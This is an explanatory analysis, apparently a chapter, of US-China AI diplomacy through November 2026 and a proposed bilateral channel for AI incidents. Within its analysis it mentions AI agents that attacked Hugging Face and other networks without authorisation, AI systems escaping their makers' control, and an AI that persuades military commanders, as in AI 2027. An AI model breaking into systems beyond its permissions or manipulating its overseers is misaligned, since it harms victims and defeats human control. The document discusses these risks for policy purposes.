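The idea of an emergency line for AI between Washington and Beijing predates the incidents of 2026. When President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Xi appeared serious about wanting one, according to the Los Angeles Times. The two governments have since held several rounds of talks about AI and announced a few agreements. None of these has required either government to give up anything it valued, so they are a fairly weak test of whether the two would cooperate in an emergency.

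### From Woodside to Claude Mythos

The first formal talks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. This seems to be the American side's account, and Chinese participants might describe the talks differently.

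Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave two explanations. He said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought China was less interested than the United States in building AGI, so loss of control seemed remote to its officials. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts the second explanation. He thinks that China is behind because it lacks computing power, and that its experts follow American AI too closely to be unaware of the risks.

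If Sullivan is right, good evidence of the danger might be enough to bring China into an alliance against a rogue AI system. If Remler is right, Chinese officials may have understood the danger in 2024 and still preferred to bargain over chips, and they could do the same in a crisis.

In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". This was easy to promise, because neither government seems to have wanted to let a machine make launch decisions. The agreement gave neither government a way to check whether the other was keeping the promise.

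Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found it uninterested. That changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose skill at breaking into computer systems alarmed officials in both capitals. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, American officials said they wanted to explore an emergency channel. The visit did not produce one, and nobody signed anything on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). At the time, Aalok Mehta of CSIS saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they regarded AI as a race that only one country could win.

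### What the two governments agreed in September

On 20 September, two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip export controls were not part of the talks. China's official account of the day, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), did not mention the proposal and said only that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues".

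Xi visited Washington later that week. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that on the night of 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but that it was not clear which incidents would count. China confirmed both the next day. In a short notice, *Urgent* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua said that the two sides would "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and would set up a channel "for AI-related incidents". The two governments use different names for the dialogue, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and China's foreign ministry does not use his term.

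Export controls had derailed the talks in 2024, but in 2026 China accepted a channel even though the Americans had kept export controls out of the discussion. Chinese officials may have become more worried after Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face. China also stood to gain from the channel. The incidents that companies had disclosed that year involved American models, so China could expect to receive more warnings than it gave. The main benefit to the United States would be that China was less likely to mistake an American company's accident for an American attack.

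### How an incident channel would have to work

Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a hospital network in Chengdu. The company has to notice that the agents are its own and tell the US government. American officials have to decide that the incident is serious enough to report, find the right person in Beijing at any hour, and give enough evidence to be believed without revealing how to attack the company's other systems. Chinese officials then have to know what to do with the warning.

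Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, an American government broadcaster, that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The US Congress has not passed such a requirement. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state government, usually within 15 days. Since November 2025 China has required companies to report major cybersecurity incidents quickly, but it is unclear whether its rules would cover a model that attacked only foreign networks.

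On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what should happen after a warning. A day earlier, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the channel was not yet operating and that the two governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

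| What the channel needs | What could go wrong without it | What existed by late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic reporting | A government cannot pass on a warning it has not received | Partial rules that neither country wrote for this purpose |
| An agreed threshold | One side stays silent about an event the other considers serious | Nothing public |
| Named contacts | A warning sits unread, as OpenAI's email to Australia did | Senior officials who already knew each other |
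| Protection of secrets | Companies and security agencies hold back the details that matter | Nothing public |
| An agreed response | One side reads the other's emergency measures as an attack | Nothing public |

The governments may have settled some of this privately. But company engineers and on-call staff at regulators are among those who would have to use the channel, and a threshold they had never heard of would be of little use to them.

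Experts disagree about where the threshold should be. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face, an American company, would probably have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. The Medicare breach in Australia would have met neither, because it did little harm and happened in a third country.

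A low threshold for warnings would give governments more time, since an AI system might break into many networks before it hurt anyone. It would also produce more warnings about minor events, and each one could reveal a weakness in a company's security. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but he expects how long it lasts to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

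Bessent has described the channel as a way for each country to report incidents involving its own models. But the victim may be the first to notice an attack and may not know whose models carried it out, as happened to Hugging Face. A better channel would also let a government ask whether an attack came from the other country's models, and would commit the other government to searching its companies' records before answering.

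### When silence looks like guilt

A communication channel can change what governments infer from each other's silence. Suppose the Chinese government sees an attack from American computers and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a company has lost control of its AI agents and a 30 per cent chance that the US government sent them. In the worked example about trust and attribution, 70 per cent confidence in a loss of control was slightly too low for cooperation.

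Suppose also, with more invented numbers, that Washington would send a warning in 80 per cent of real accidents, but would send a false one in only 20 per cent of deliberate attacks because Beijing could probably expose the lie. If a warning arrives, Beijing's confidence that it was an accident rises to

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90

That is enough for cooperation. If no warning arrives, its confidence falls to

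(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37

Now that the channel exists, Washington's silence makes a deliberate attack the more likely explanation, whereas before it would have meant little. But Washington would also be silent if it did not yet know that an accident had happened, and OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to discover that its agents were responsible. The channel could therefore make a misunderstanding more likely if companies are slow to find or report their accidents.

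A warning is more useful if it is hard to fake. If Washington would send the same message after an attack as after an accident, Beijing should ignore it and remain 70 per cent sure. To be believed, American officials might have to hand over records of how the agents had behaved, the kind of information that companies and intelligence agencies most want to protect. According to EconoTimes, Chan suggests starting with technical information that reveals no sensitive details. This would be easier to agree on but might not convince anyone during a real attack.

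A warning might not prevent escalation even if the country receiving it believed it. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond to an incident, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

### Rivalry in the same weeks

In a speech about relations with China on 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more cautious the same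 day, saying that there had been technical-level conversations but that the governments had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

Six days later, and three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that made it harder for Chinese companies to get advanced chips or rent them in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent's Treasury was therefore negotiating the incident channel while drafting restrictions on China's AI industry. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

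The United States had also just signed an agreement with nine partner countries to protect AI supply chains. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in the field, VOA reported.

Bessent sees no contradiction between cooperation and rivalry. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A lead may well help defend against such attacks, but it would do much less to stop an American system from escaping its makers' control. The country with the lead will also probably build the most dangerous systems first, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the American lead was the larger part of the problem.

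But the November chip rule did not end the talks. Xi still met Trump and welcomed him unusually warmly, which suggests that cooperation that demands little of either side can continue despite serious rivalry. Cooperation and rivalry might be harder to separate in an emergency. Regaining control of an AI system could require the two governments to discuss which data centres had the most powerful chips and who was renting them, and the rule had just made this a subject of dispute.

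### What came out of Shenzhen

The dialogue's next round was due in November, and experts who spoke to VOA had expected it around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18–19 November. No English-language report of a separate meeting seems to have appeared. The leaders' meeting at the summit may have replaced it, or officials may have met without announcing it. Neither government published a threshold, a list of contacts or a start date for the channel.

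The two sides described the leaders' meeting differently. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This phrase is weak evidence that Chinese officials now take loss of control more seriously than their delegation did in Switzerland, because China's Global AI Governance Initiative had used almost the same words in October 2023, before those talks.

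On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). VOA pointed out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed to it in conversation, but the public evidence comes from one American official.

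It is also unclear what they agreed. In the same interview Bessent said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would allow AI systems to carry out smaller operations alone. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Bessent's condition would be met even if an officer approved whatever the system proposed, or if an AI system persuaded the commanders, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*.

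On the same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), but he gave no details. In Shenzhen he had just rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He may see no conflict between these positions, since a deal between two leaders doesn't give power to an international body. But other governments would have no reason to follow rules that Washington and Beijing made without them.

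### A start or a limit

Some experts think the channel could become more useful. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is more pessimistic. He thinks the September summit may already have achieved close to the most the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead in AI and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talking could help each government understand the risks.

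The record since 2023 gives the optimists some support. The Trump administration had little interest in these talks until Mythos appeared, and it proposed the channel after the attack on Hugging Face. Alarming events seem to have made one government more willing to talk quite quickly, before any of them had done much damage. A worse incident might make it more willing still, and officials who already knew their counterparts could then act sooner.

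But everything the two governments have agreed on so far required little sacrifice from either, which is also what one would expect if McGuire is right. They have promised to talk, to warn each other under unspecified conditions, and to keep humans involved in decisions that neither is known to have wanted to hand over to AI. They made no concessions on chips, where cooperation would have required a larger sacrifice.

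China and the United States also have a poor record of using emergency lines when relations are at their worst. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Chinese leaders might be more willing to answer a call about an AI system that threatened China too, but they would have to answer before they knew what the call was about.

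The arrangement also depends heavily on a few people. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". The two were due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. A new Congress will take office in January, and its Democrats are expected to press for tighter chip controls. Monthly tests of the line by technical staff in both capitals would be less affected by such changes than a friendship between two presidents, and would probably show sooner whether anyone answers.
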